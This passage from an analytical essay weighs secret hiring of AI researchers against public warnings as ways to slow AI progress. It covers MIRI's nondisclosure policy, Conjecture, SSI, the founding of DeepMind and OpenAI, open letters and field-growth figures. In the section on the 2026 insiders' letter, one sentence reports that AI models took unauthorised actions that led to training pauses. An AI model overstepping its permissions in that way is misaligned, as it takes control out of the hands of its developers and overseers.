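The brainstorming thread suggested hiring a well-known AI researcher for credibility, which, unlike secret hiring, would work only if people heard about it. The Singularity Institute said it had already convinced a few prominent researchers that AGI research was dangerous. The contributor who described the idea worried that the appointment could make headlines and invite comment from people who knew little about the subject.

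Secret employment gives researchers part of the line of retreat that Wei Dai's questioner wanted, since they keep their skills, salary and subject. But they don't build up the publications that would help them find another job. A five-year gap would hurt a new graduate more than a professor with a long record.

### How long secrecy delays others

Suppose a researcher makes a discovery that someone else would have made *g* months later, and the employer keeps it secret for *h* months. Publication would have given everyone the discovery at once, whereas secrecy makes everyone else wait *g* or *h* months, whichever is shorter. If the researcher had left AI instead, everyone would have waited *g* months. Secret hiring therefore cannot delay a discovery for longer than a change of career would, and a leak shortens the delay. Its advantages are that some people who would never leave the field would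 accept a secret job, and that the employer can use the discovery in safety research.

Cryptography provides a clear example. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key, and GCHQ kept it secret. In 1977 three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method, which became one of the foundations of internet security. GCHQ revealed Cocks's work in 1997, so 24 years of secrecy delayed the method's public appearance by only about four.

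An employer usually will not know *g* or *h* in advance. If rediscovery and leaks both occur at random, after *G* and *H* months on average, the expected delay is 1/(1/*G* + 1/*H*) months.

| Average time until rediscovery | Average time until a leak | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | No leaks | 24 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 16 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 6 months | No leaks | 6 months |
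| 6 months | 4 years | 5.3 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 4 months |

Good security helps a group most when it is far ahead. Extending the time until a leak from one year to four adds eight months to the group's lead if rediscovery takes two years on average, but less than six weeks if it takes six months.

Recent AI research looks more like the second case. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain the training in detail, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published a description of its method. OpenAI had probably shortened the gap by showing rivals that the approach worked, which a group that released nothing would not have done.

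These figures are also an upper limit on the delay to *D*, the deadline set by superintelligence, because developers may be able to reach the same point by another route or may be waiting for better computers anyway. The employer must guess which results need hiding, which is as hard as guessing which research to discourage.

Withholding results works best if everyone close to the discovery takes part. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish findings that bore on a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that contained impurities, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this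 held back the German programme.

Researchers who stop publishing can also reveal that they are working in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If several of the most promising AI researchers stopped publishing in the same year, rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

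### Objections from the forum

One reader of *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* called secret progress the worst kind because he thought it was the most likely to leave mistakes uncaught and to turn out disruptive and unpleasant for most people.

Addressing the first of these worries makes leaks more likely, because it requires more people to check the work. Suppose each person who checks a piece of work has a 20% chance of noticing a serious mistake. Five colleagues would all miss it about a third of the time, and 20 would all miss it about 1% of the time. But if each person also has a 2% chance of leaking the work in a given year, the chance of a leak that year rises from about 10% with five people to 33% with 20. Secrecy also excludes outsiders, who are especially useful as reviewers because they do not share the group's habits of thought.

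Mistakes could be catastrophic if the group builds a powerful system, but they matter much less if it only does research and stores the results. The same is true of the second worry, about disruption. Steady progress inside a hidden group looks like a sudden leap to everyone else. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but the company did not announce this until January 2016, less than two months before the match against Lee Sedol. Society can adjust to a surprise in a board game much more easily than to the sudden appearance of a superintelligence.

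Readers also doubted that a small group could compete. When one said that AI required huge teams, another replied that IBM's Watson had begun with two or three people, and that IBM added resources after seeing its potential. A third thought that a small secret group would be in serious trouble, and that its main hope was an acquisition or a merger. Watson's history supports both sides, since a few people can have the original idea but may need a large company to develop it. These objections don't defeat Wei Dai's own version, which only requires the hidden researchers to be good enough that others would miss their work, not to win a race.

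Another reader asked how anyone could tell whether a small secret group would do better or worse at saving the world than the global scientific and military establishment. The reader also asked whether there were strong arguments either way. No one in the thread offered a test an outsider could apply.

In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one participant advised people with ideas about AGI to join a responsible group and not to publish. The participant expected such a group to share its own insights with new members only after a long probation and a lifetime commitment. A critic called this security through obscurity and said that open discussion would give the community a chance to keep safety central. The first participant replied that no tested alternative existed, and that the closest precedent was the major military powers' decades-long effort after the Second World War to restrict the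 spread of certain scientific knowledge.

In a later exchange about a secret team that would build Friendly AI, one participant hoped to rely on the kind of security that had "mostly worked" for the Manhattan Project. Another replied that defenders of secrets have to spend far more than the people trying to steal them. The Manhattan Project kept its work from Germany and Japan, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union enough information to copy the American plutonium bomb, and it tested the copy in 1949. A single rich donor could fund a team discreetly, but such a team might be too small, and it would struggle to attract talent.

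### Wei Dai's unpublished papers

Wei Dai himself practised a simpler form of secrecy when he refused to co-author academic papers on updateless decision theory. One person can do this without an employer, a budget or any security, but Wei Dai gave up academic credit for his best-known idea apart from his work in cryptography.

The refusal could have only a limited effect, because he had already described the theory on LessWrong in 2009, where anyone who searched for it could read it. He was withholding the attention and respectability that come with an academic paper, and perhaps the improvements that reviewers would have suggested.

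The papers probably would not have advanced capabilities. A critic in the later exchange about a secret team thought that MIRI was shortening the time to AGI by working on decision theory and on reasoning under logical uncertainty. MIRI went on to publish on both subjects. In 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that machine learning researchers were not using the resulting theories and that nobody had meant them to. The theories could still have become useful later, but the lack of a practical use by 2018 suggests that Wei Dai's sacrifice delayed very little, though he could not have known this in 2012.

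### MIRI's secret research

MIRI tried secrecy on a larger scale. In its *2018 Update* (November 2018), Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered a programme MIRI began in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI thought the resulting systems were too opaque to make safe and wanted to find new foundations that people could understand and direct.

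Soares used two comparisons to explain why such work might be dangerous to publish. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. It helps people control errors but does not make computers faster, so a safety discovery of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped people discover the machine learning methods that can. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He thought publication would be less risky if deep learning was already close to AGI, because people would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into capabilities. However, he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

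His other reasons mainly concerned the speed of MIRI's own work. Researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not examined, and said they could think more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. According to one forum participant, MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The new policy let colleagues discuss an idea before deciding whether it was safe to publish. On balance, MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its research significantly, so the policy was meant to make *S*, the date of a solution, earlier, as well as to avoid making *D* earlier.

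MIRI's recruits also differed from the people Wei Dai wanted to hire. MIRI sought mathematicians and software engineers who were not necessarily working on AI. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names one of them, Edward Kmett, known for his work on the programming language Haskell. Hiring him took little away from capabilities research. MIRI's experience is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about removing researchers from the field.

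#### The costs

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and notice promising researchers, visitors could offer less useful criticism, and donors would find it harder to judge the work. Other safety researchers would learn less from MIRI and might waste time rediscovering its results. Soares said he was not very worried about holding back other researchers, because most of those who had read MIRI's papers had misunderstood why it was doing the research.

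Recruitment and funding held up at first. By the time of its 2018 review, MIRI had gained three research staff since late 2017. It thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019, with nine or ten still possible. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy but not counting a further grant of $563,000, and it decided not to hold a formal fundraiser. Nobody knows how many people or donors it would have attracted if it had published more. It also had nearly two decades of public work behind it, which a new secret group would lack.

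In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the approaches that other groups were pursuing openly.

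This does not show that secrecy caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails and MIRI was attempting something very difficult. More outside criticism might have exposed a flaw earlier, or it might have used up time that MIRI had deliberately saved. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the work. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, or why it succeeded or failed. Other researchers may therefore repeat MIRI's mistakes.

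Even MIRI's supporters had little evidence that the policy was working. Soares had said that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI can trust successors at least as capable as itself. A forum reader later cited this in support of the policy, but the paper had not yet appeared, and the reader said he simply trusted Soares to be telling the truth.

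MIRI's secrecy probably did little to delay AGI. The programme produced less than MIRI had hoped, and the strongest AI systems of the following years came from the gradient descent methods that MIRI was trying to replace. Soares had thought publication would be less risky in a case close to this one.

#### Passing on the results

Secret safety research helps only if its results eventually reach the people who build advanced AI. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making an arbitrary AGI project's system safe by handing over results shortly before the project destroyed the world. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning, though it did not have to be at MIRI.

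A developer could hardly design a system around research it had never seen. MIRI's 2018 policy left open the possibility of sharing results early with other closed safety groups, or with a project that had good security and was committed to the common good. MIRI would then have had to judge which projects to trust, and would have faced much the same difficulty that outsiders had in judging MIRI.

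MIRI later shifted from technical research to communications and policy. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as something MIRI had never tried before.

### Conjecture

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022, came closer to Wei Dai's description. Leahy and Black had helped to start EleutherAI and build the language models it released. At Conjecture they worked on alignment, and the company's leaders thought some results were too dangerous to publish. Leahy and Black could keep using their experience of building capable models while holding back what they learned.

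In July 2022 Conjecture published its internal policy on information hazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The policy was mainly concerned with information that would speed up AGI, and it classed information as secret (for named individuals), private (for particular groups) or public. Restricting secrets within the company means fewer people can leak them, but it also prevents colleagues from checking each other's work. Forum users had already argued about similar secrecy at MIRI. Some thought it absurd or psychologically harmful to keep projects from coworkers, while others pointed out that military contractors do so routinely.

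Conjecture released the policy partly so that outsiders could hold it to account. They could judge the rules, but they could not see the secrets or check that staff followed the rules. The company published some of its interpretability research, but outsiders cannot tell how much its silence on other subjects delayed anyone.

The stated purpose of Conjecture's secrecy was to avoid speeding up AGI, but the company also had investors and planned to sell products that used AI. Such a company benefits from keeping good ideas to itself whether or not they are dangerous. By 2023 its CEO, Connor Leahy, was publicly campaigning for limits on AI development.

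### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until that was done. It closely resembled the small hidden team that readers had discussed in 2012, except that its existence was public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that SSI had about 20 employees, discouraged them from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocked radio signals.

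SSI's purpose was the opposite of Wei Dai's. In its founding statement, SSI promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Hiring a brilliant researcher to do this in secret slows other companies, which lose both the researcher and the results, but it may also lead to someone building a superintelligence sooner. Whether that is good depends almost entirely on whether SSI is right about safety, and SSI has published very little that would help an outsider judge.

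The comparison with 2012 is otherwise quite close. In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI, according to CNBC. The LessWrong reader had called acquisition a small secret group's main hope, but Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. By that November SSI had raised about $3 billion and released no product. In an interview that month, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do and prepare. SSI had planned to go straight to superintelligence, so this was a partial concession to the old worry about sudden outcomes.

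The proposal has become much more expensive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, less than a tenth of the largest signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered in 2025. Researchers who accept the argument may work for less, but the best capabilities research now also needs a great deal of computing power. To let a leading researcher continue a life's work in secret, an employer would have to pay for both the salary and the computing power, and hide or explain the spending.

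### Secrecy at the large companies

The largest AI companies now employ many of the most promising researchers and keep much of their work secret, mainly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

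In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of its research papers, including a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. Current and former staff said the aim was to protect Google's lead. One doubted that the company would now publish the 2017 research that introduced the transformer. Google published that design openly and every rival based its language models on it, so a similar policy in 2017 might have delayed progress considerably, though only until another group found something as good.

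A six-month wait delays rivals by the full six months if they would have taken at least that long to find the same result. Google can use the result immediately, though, and because it is one of the leading developers, the wait may not slow progress at the frontier. Wei Dai's plan would have kept the results from all developers.

Google DeepMind also restricts where its researchers go next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for six months, or up to a year for some senior people, while Google kept paying them. California, where many of DeepMind's rivals are based, does not enforce such agreements.

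Google is therefore paying some skilled AI researchers not to work on AI, which advocates of slowing the field have proposed but never done on any scale. Google has not said how many people are affected. Even if 2.5% of the field's researchers were on such leave at any time, the delay under the simple model of replaceability would be only about four days a year. Google also has no reason to extend the leave once the researchers' knowledge is out of date, and they can then join a rival.

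## Does publicity keep people out of AI or draw them in?

In *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, Wei Dai hoped that publicity would lead the most promising people to choose another field before training in AI. A student who does this has no AI career to give up and needs no line of retreat.

A LessWrong commenter later made a fuller case for warning students. The commenter thought that only a few dozen or a few hundred researchers would contribute much to AGI, but that neither they nor their teachers and employers could tell who they would be. AI companies therefore have to train and employ many thousands of people to be sure of getting those few. If a general warning kept 5% of talented students out of AI, it would also keep out about 5% of the future leaders, without anyone having to identify them early. This assumes that the warning would work as well on exceptional people as on everyone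 else.

Some people had doubts about publicity in 2012, including the brainstorming contributor who was wary of comment from the general public. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of LessWrong posts on strategy, listed whether any publicity for AI risk could be bad among its open questions. One participant, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, answered that anything that made the subject seem fit only for cranks was bad. Both worries were about people who would dismiss the warning, but some of the people who took it seriously went on to found AI companies.

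### The attention hazard

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the attention hazard, the risk that pointing to a dangerous possibility makes it more likely, even if the facts are already public. Anyone who warns that AI could decide the future of humanity is also saying that AI could be extremely powerful, and an ambitious person may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

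There are examples from other fields. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily such weapons could be made. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built the first one. After the war, the number of new physics PhDs in the United States grew faster than in any other field, though military funding was a large part of the reason.

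An investor can fully accept the warning and still want to invest. Suppose a start-up has a 1% chance of building AGI, and success would be worth $1 trillion to its owners. The expected value is $10 billion. If AGI caused a catastrophe, the harm would fall on everyone on Earth, and the investor would bear only one person's share.

Governments may react in the same way. A reader of Wei Dai's post recalled that the US National Security Agency had slightly delayed the commercial use of cryptography by classing it as a weapon, and thought the same might happen to AI. But governments also want weapons, especially ones their rivals might get first.

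Publicity can increase the number of people entering AI even if it deters people more effectively than it attracts them. Let *p* be the share of talented students who already plan to enter AI, *d* the share of them that publicity keeps out, and *a* the share of the rest that it draws in. Publicity reduces entry only if *dp* is greater than *a*(1 − *p*). The table shows the result for 10,000 students if *d* is 5% and *a* is 1%.

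| Share already planning to enter AI | Kept out | Drawn in | Change in entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 95 | +70 |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | +40 |
| 25% | 125 | 75 | −50 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | −200 |

These percentages are invented, but they show how the effect of publicity depends on how many students already planned to enter AI. With these values, publicity increases entry whenever fewer than one in six had planned to. AI was a fairly small field in 2012, so publicity could deter few people and attract many. AI is a much more common choice now, so the same campaign would be more likely to reduce entry. The table leaves out investors, and a single investor can fund many researchers.

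Another LessWrong commenter drew these influences as a diagram. As AI becomes more powerful, people see it as less safe, which should discourage some from general AI work and encourage others to work on safety. More powerful AI also earns more money, which attracts people to general AI work. Campaigners can try to strengthen the effect of safety concerns, but they have little control over the effect of money.

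### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes how DeepMind found its first major investor. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted money to build AGI, and Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute organised and Peter Thiel supported. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Hassabis won him over at a party at Thiel's house, starting with a conversation about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

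The institute's contacts helped DeepMind, but its warnings did not give the founders the idea of building AGI. Legg had worked at an AI start-up with similar ambitions about ten years earlier and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. Hassabis told the reporters he had spent a year preparing for the meeting with Thiel. Someone that determined would probably have approached other investors if Yudkowsky had not made the introduction.

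Finding one might have taken a long time, though. Metz and colleagues say that few people were interested in AI in 2010, and Sam Altman recalled in Fortune (2025) that even in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project.

The market for AI researchers changed in late 2012, after AlexNet's success. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. They declined and held an auction in which Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for them. They joined Google for $44 million, although the bids were still rising. After that, a strong team working on neural networks could probably have raised money whatever investors thought of AGI. The introduction to Thiel therefore seems unlikely to have brought DeepMind's start forward by more than about two years. Its effect on AI as a whole was probably smaller, since large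 companies were already competing for researchers before DeepMind published its best-known early work.

The warnings may also have affected how the founders saw their own role. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world. Suleyman said the goal was to reduce the downsides of AI, not to pause its development. In 2012, a participant in *AI Risk and Opportunity* had a related worry, that researchers who learned about a safety problem together with guidelines that seemed to solve it might be worse off than if they had never heard of the problem.

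Concern about safety did influence the sale of DeepMind. Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee its AGI work. Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million and kept developing the technology there.

### Elon Musk and OpenAI

The clearest case of a warning leading to an investment is a lunch at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in about 2012. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of this, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. DeepMind already had other backers, so it would almost certainly have survived without his money.

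Musk's alarm had larger consequences in 2015, when he and Altman founded OpenAI. In his lawsuit against the company, Musk told a jury that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Metz and colleagues date that argument to Musk's birthday party in July 2015.

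The emails suggest a different order of events. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and by 24 June Musk had agreed to a detailed plan. If the party was in July, the project had already begun by then, though Page's insult may have made Musk more determined.

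In 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book in a blog post in early 2015, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Wei Dai's supporters would have hoped that people who believed this would stay out of AI, but Altman concluded the opposite because he also believed that nobody could stop AI, so staying out would only leave it to Google. Publicity about the danger does not weaken that argument, and may strengthen it by making a rival's success seem more frightening.

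Concern about AI also helped with recruitment. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to "attract top talent". In his draft, he admitted that other employers would pay more, but hoped that the best people would care most about the organisation's purpose. He then advised the new staff to look for brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, much the same young people Wei Dai had wanted to keep out of AI, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough.

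Altman also suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever responded to a correspondent's argument that open research could make AI more dangerous. He said OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced, but he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime.

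However, the emails do not show OpenAI drawing many newcomers into AI. Most of the people they discuss hiring already worked for Google, Facebook or DeepMind, or had offers from them. Sutskever had been at Google since the auction. Without OpenAI, most of its first researchers would probably have done similar work for larger companies.

The new rivalry may have mattered more, because fear of a rival became a reason to go faster. When Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, he asked to raise everyone's pay, and each member of the founding team got another $100,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

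It is harder to say what would have happened without OpenAI. Musk testified, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI would not exist without him because he had the idea, recruited the key people and provided all the early money. He was suing the company, so he had an obvious reason to say this. Altman proposed the project in the emails, but Musk's name and his offer to cover any shortfall in a promised $1 billion clearly made it easier to start. Musk also testified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. If that was even roughly true, AI research would have continued without OpenAI, but Google would have faced less pressure to release what it built. Google demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 without opening it to the public, and rushed out a product only after ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI may therefore have brought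 the public boom in AI forward by a year or more, although nobody can check this.

The same thing happened in 2021. Metz and colleagues describe how Dario Amodei and about 15 others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they disliked OpenAI's commercial direction. They planned to build AI under much tighter controls. Two years later Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

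Supporters of AI safety disagree about whether all this was a disaster. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Replying to criticism of Yudkowsky, a LessWrong commenter argued that without OpenAI and DeepMind, AGI might have come from finance or from companies that cared even less about safety. A defender of the companies can accept that they brought superintelligence closer and still argue that they sped up safety work more. But having more careful people in charge helps only if they stay careful under competition.

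### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces a tweet from 3 February 2023 in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to prevent this. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted news story, raises that possibility and says Altman declined to comment, while The Spectator's *The end is nigh* treats the remark about OpenAI as genuine credit. The claim about DeepMind has independent support, since Metz and colleagues also describe the introduction to Thiel. Altman should know why he started OpenAI, but in his May 2015 email he gives Google as the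 reason and does not mention Yudkowsky.

The claim that nobody did more than Yudkowsky to accelerate AGI is much less plausible. Hinton's work on neural networks and Google's invention of the transformer contributed directly to today's systems. People curious about superintelligence could also have found the idea elsewhere. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Ray Kurzweil's optimistic books about AI sold widely. Yudkowsky may have brought some founders to the subject earlier, or made them worry about it more, without being the only reason they became interested in it.

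Stories like these also give a biased picture of publicity's overall effect. Someone who hears a warning about AI and starts a famous company will probably tell reporters about it, but a student who becomes a doctor after hearing the same warning has no reason to, and reporters wouldn't think to ask.

### Open letters and protests

The public campaigns that began in 2023 reached far more people than the Singularity Institute had. The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

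No leading company agreed to the pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Amazon and Google invested heavily in Anthropic later that year. Musk signed the letter when he was already starting his own AI company, xAI, which he had registered earlier in the month the letter appeared. At the 2026 trial he argued that AI would be safe only if people seeking profit did not control it, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

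In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The statement contained no call for anyone to stop, which made it easier for the heads of AI companies to support. In July OpenAI created a team to study the control of superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders resigned. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a research institute to test advanced models.

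The campaigns may have contributed to these changes, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI a political subject anyway. The two campaigns were also only about two months apart, so it is hard to separate their effects.

The hunger strikers of September 2025 were far fewer and made more direct demands. Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi, who had once worked on AI safety, began a strike outside Google DeepMind and was joined by Denys Sheremet. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies did too.

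Neither company stopped its work. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. This was close to Trazzi's request, but Hassabis had already spent years calling for international cooperation. He made no formal commitment, and he risked little by making the statement because one uncooperative rival would be enough to prevent a pause.

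In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the statement had over 50,000 signatures from a bipartisan coalition. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with politicians, celebrities and religious leaders. About two weeks later Microsoft announced a new superintelligence team under Suleyman. Microsoft must have planned the team before the statement appeared, so the announcement is evidence that the statement did not deter the company, but not that it caused a backlash.

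Unlike the other letters, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for a coordinated slowdown, came from employees of AI companies writing about their own industry. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta when the letter launched on 28 July. The signatories included Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The number of signatures had passed 1,200 by 30 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

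The letter was about automated AI development, meaning AI research done largely by AI, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune called the language careful and slightly vague, possibly because of government restrictions earlier that year. Those restrictions had already affected the companies more than any open letter had. Export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models after officials examined it.

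The day after the launch, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, Axios reported. That summer's training pauses followed unauthorised actions by the models. The letter may have made the pauses easier for managers to defend to staff and investors, though there is no direct evidence of this. It may also have created its own attention hazard, because a statement from more than a thousand insiders that AI may soon automate AI research is valuable information even to an investor who ignores the warning.

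### Who enters the field?

The number of people in AI has grown greatly since 2012. The NeurIPS conference received 1,467 paper submissions that year, 12,343 in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025. One researcher can submit several papers, but an increase this large leaves no doubt that the field has grown. The share of new computer science PhDs at American universities who specialised in AI also rose, from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021, according to Stanford's AI Index.

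The PhD figures cannot show whether the 2023 letters deterred anyone, because a doctorate often takes five or six years. People who finished in 2021 had usually entered the field by about 2016, and a student who was 18 when the pause letter appeared may not finish a doctorate until after 2030. Undergraduates' choices of major respond sooner. Many American computing departments lost students in autumn 2025, but worries about programming jobs are an obvious explanation. At MIT, a degree in AI and decision-making became the second most popular major around the same time, so some students may have moved from general computing to AI.

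Safety research has grown too, from a far smaller base. Stephen McAleese went through the field's organisations and estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on governance and related subjects. In 2025 he estimated about 600 and 500. NeurIPS submissions also roughly doubled over those three years, from 10,411 in 2022. Technical safety research seems to have grown at about the same rate as AI research in general, while governance work grew faster.

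A warning can also draw people into safety research who later contribute to capabilities, as the founding of Anthropic shows. To count new safety researchers as people kept out of capabilities research, one would have to follow their careers for several years. McAleese's totals do not show how many of them would otherwise have worked on capabilities, or how many came from physics, law or another field.

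In a survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates published in 2024, 40% thought that extinction risk from AI should be as urgent a priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Half worried that AI would harm their job prospects, and more than half wanted more courses on AI's future effects. The results show that many students had heard the warning about extinction and took it seriously, but they don't include how many avoided an AI career because of it. The demand for more courses also suggests that at least some worried students were becoming more interested in AI.

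Forbes reported in 2025 on students who had left Harvard and MIT because they feared advanced AI or expected it to arrive soon. One of them, Alice Blair, went to work for the Center for AI Safety, and another, Adam Kaufman, joined Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Both responded to the danger by going into AI safety, which would count as a success for safety recruitment, but Wei Dai hoped that promising people would work outside AI altogether.

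Publicity may keep some people out of AI even while the number entering rises, because that number might have risen faster without it. If the number of students choosing AI rose by 20% at universities where campaigners gave talks and by 25% at similar universities where they did not, the talks would appear to have reduced growth by five percentage points. Someone who looked only at the universities with talks might conclude that the talks had attracted people. A study would need to include the universities without talks to separate the effect of publicity from the effects of high salaries, new products and news coverage.

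Campaigners could run such a study by choosing at random which students to invite to a talk and checking several years later what work they did. If 10% of students normally entered AI and the invitation reduced this to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole universities, because students at the same university influence each other. Even a study of that size would probably include too few future founders or leading scientists to show how publicity affects them, and one person like Musk or Hassabis could affect AI more than everyone the talks had kept out.

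## What does each approach cost in reputation and trust?

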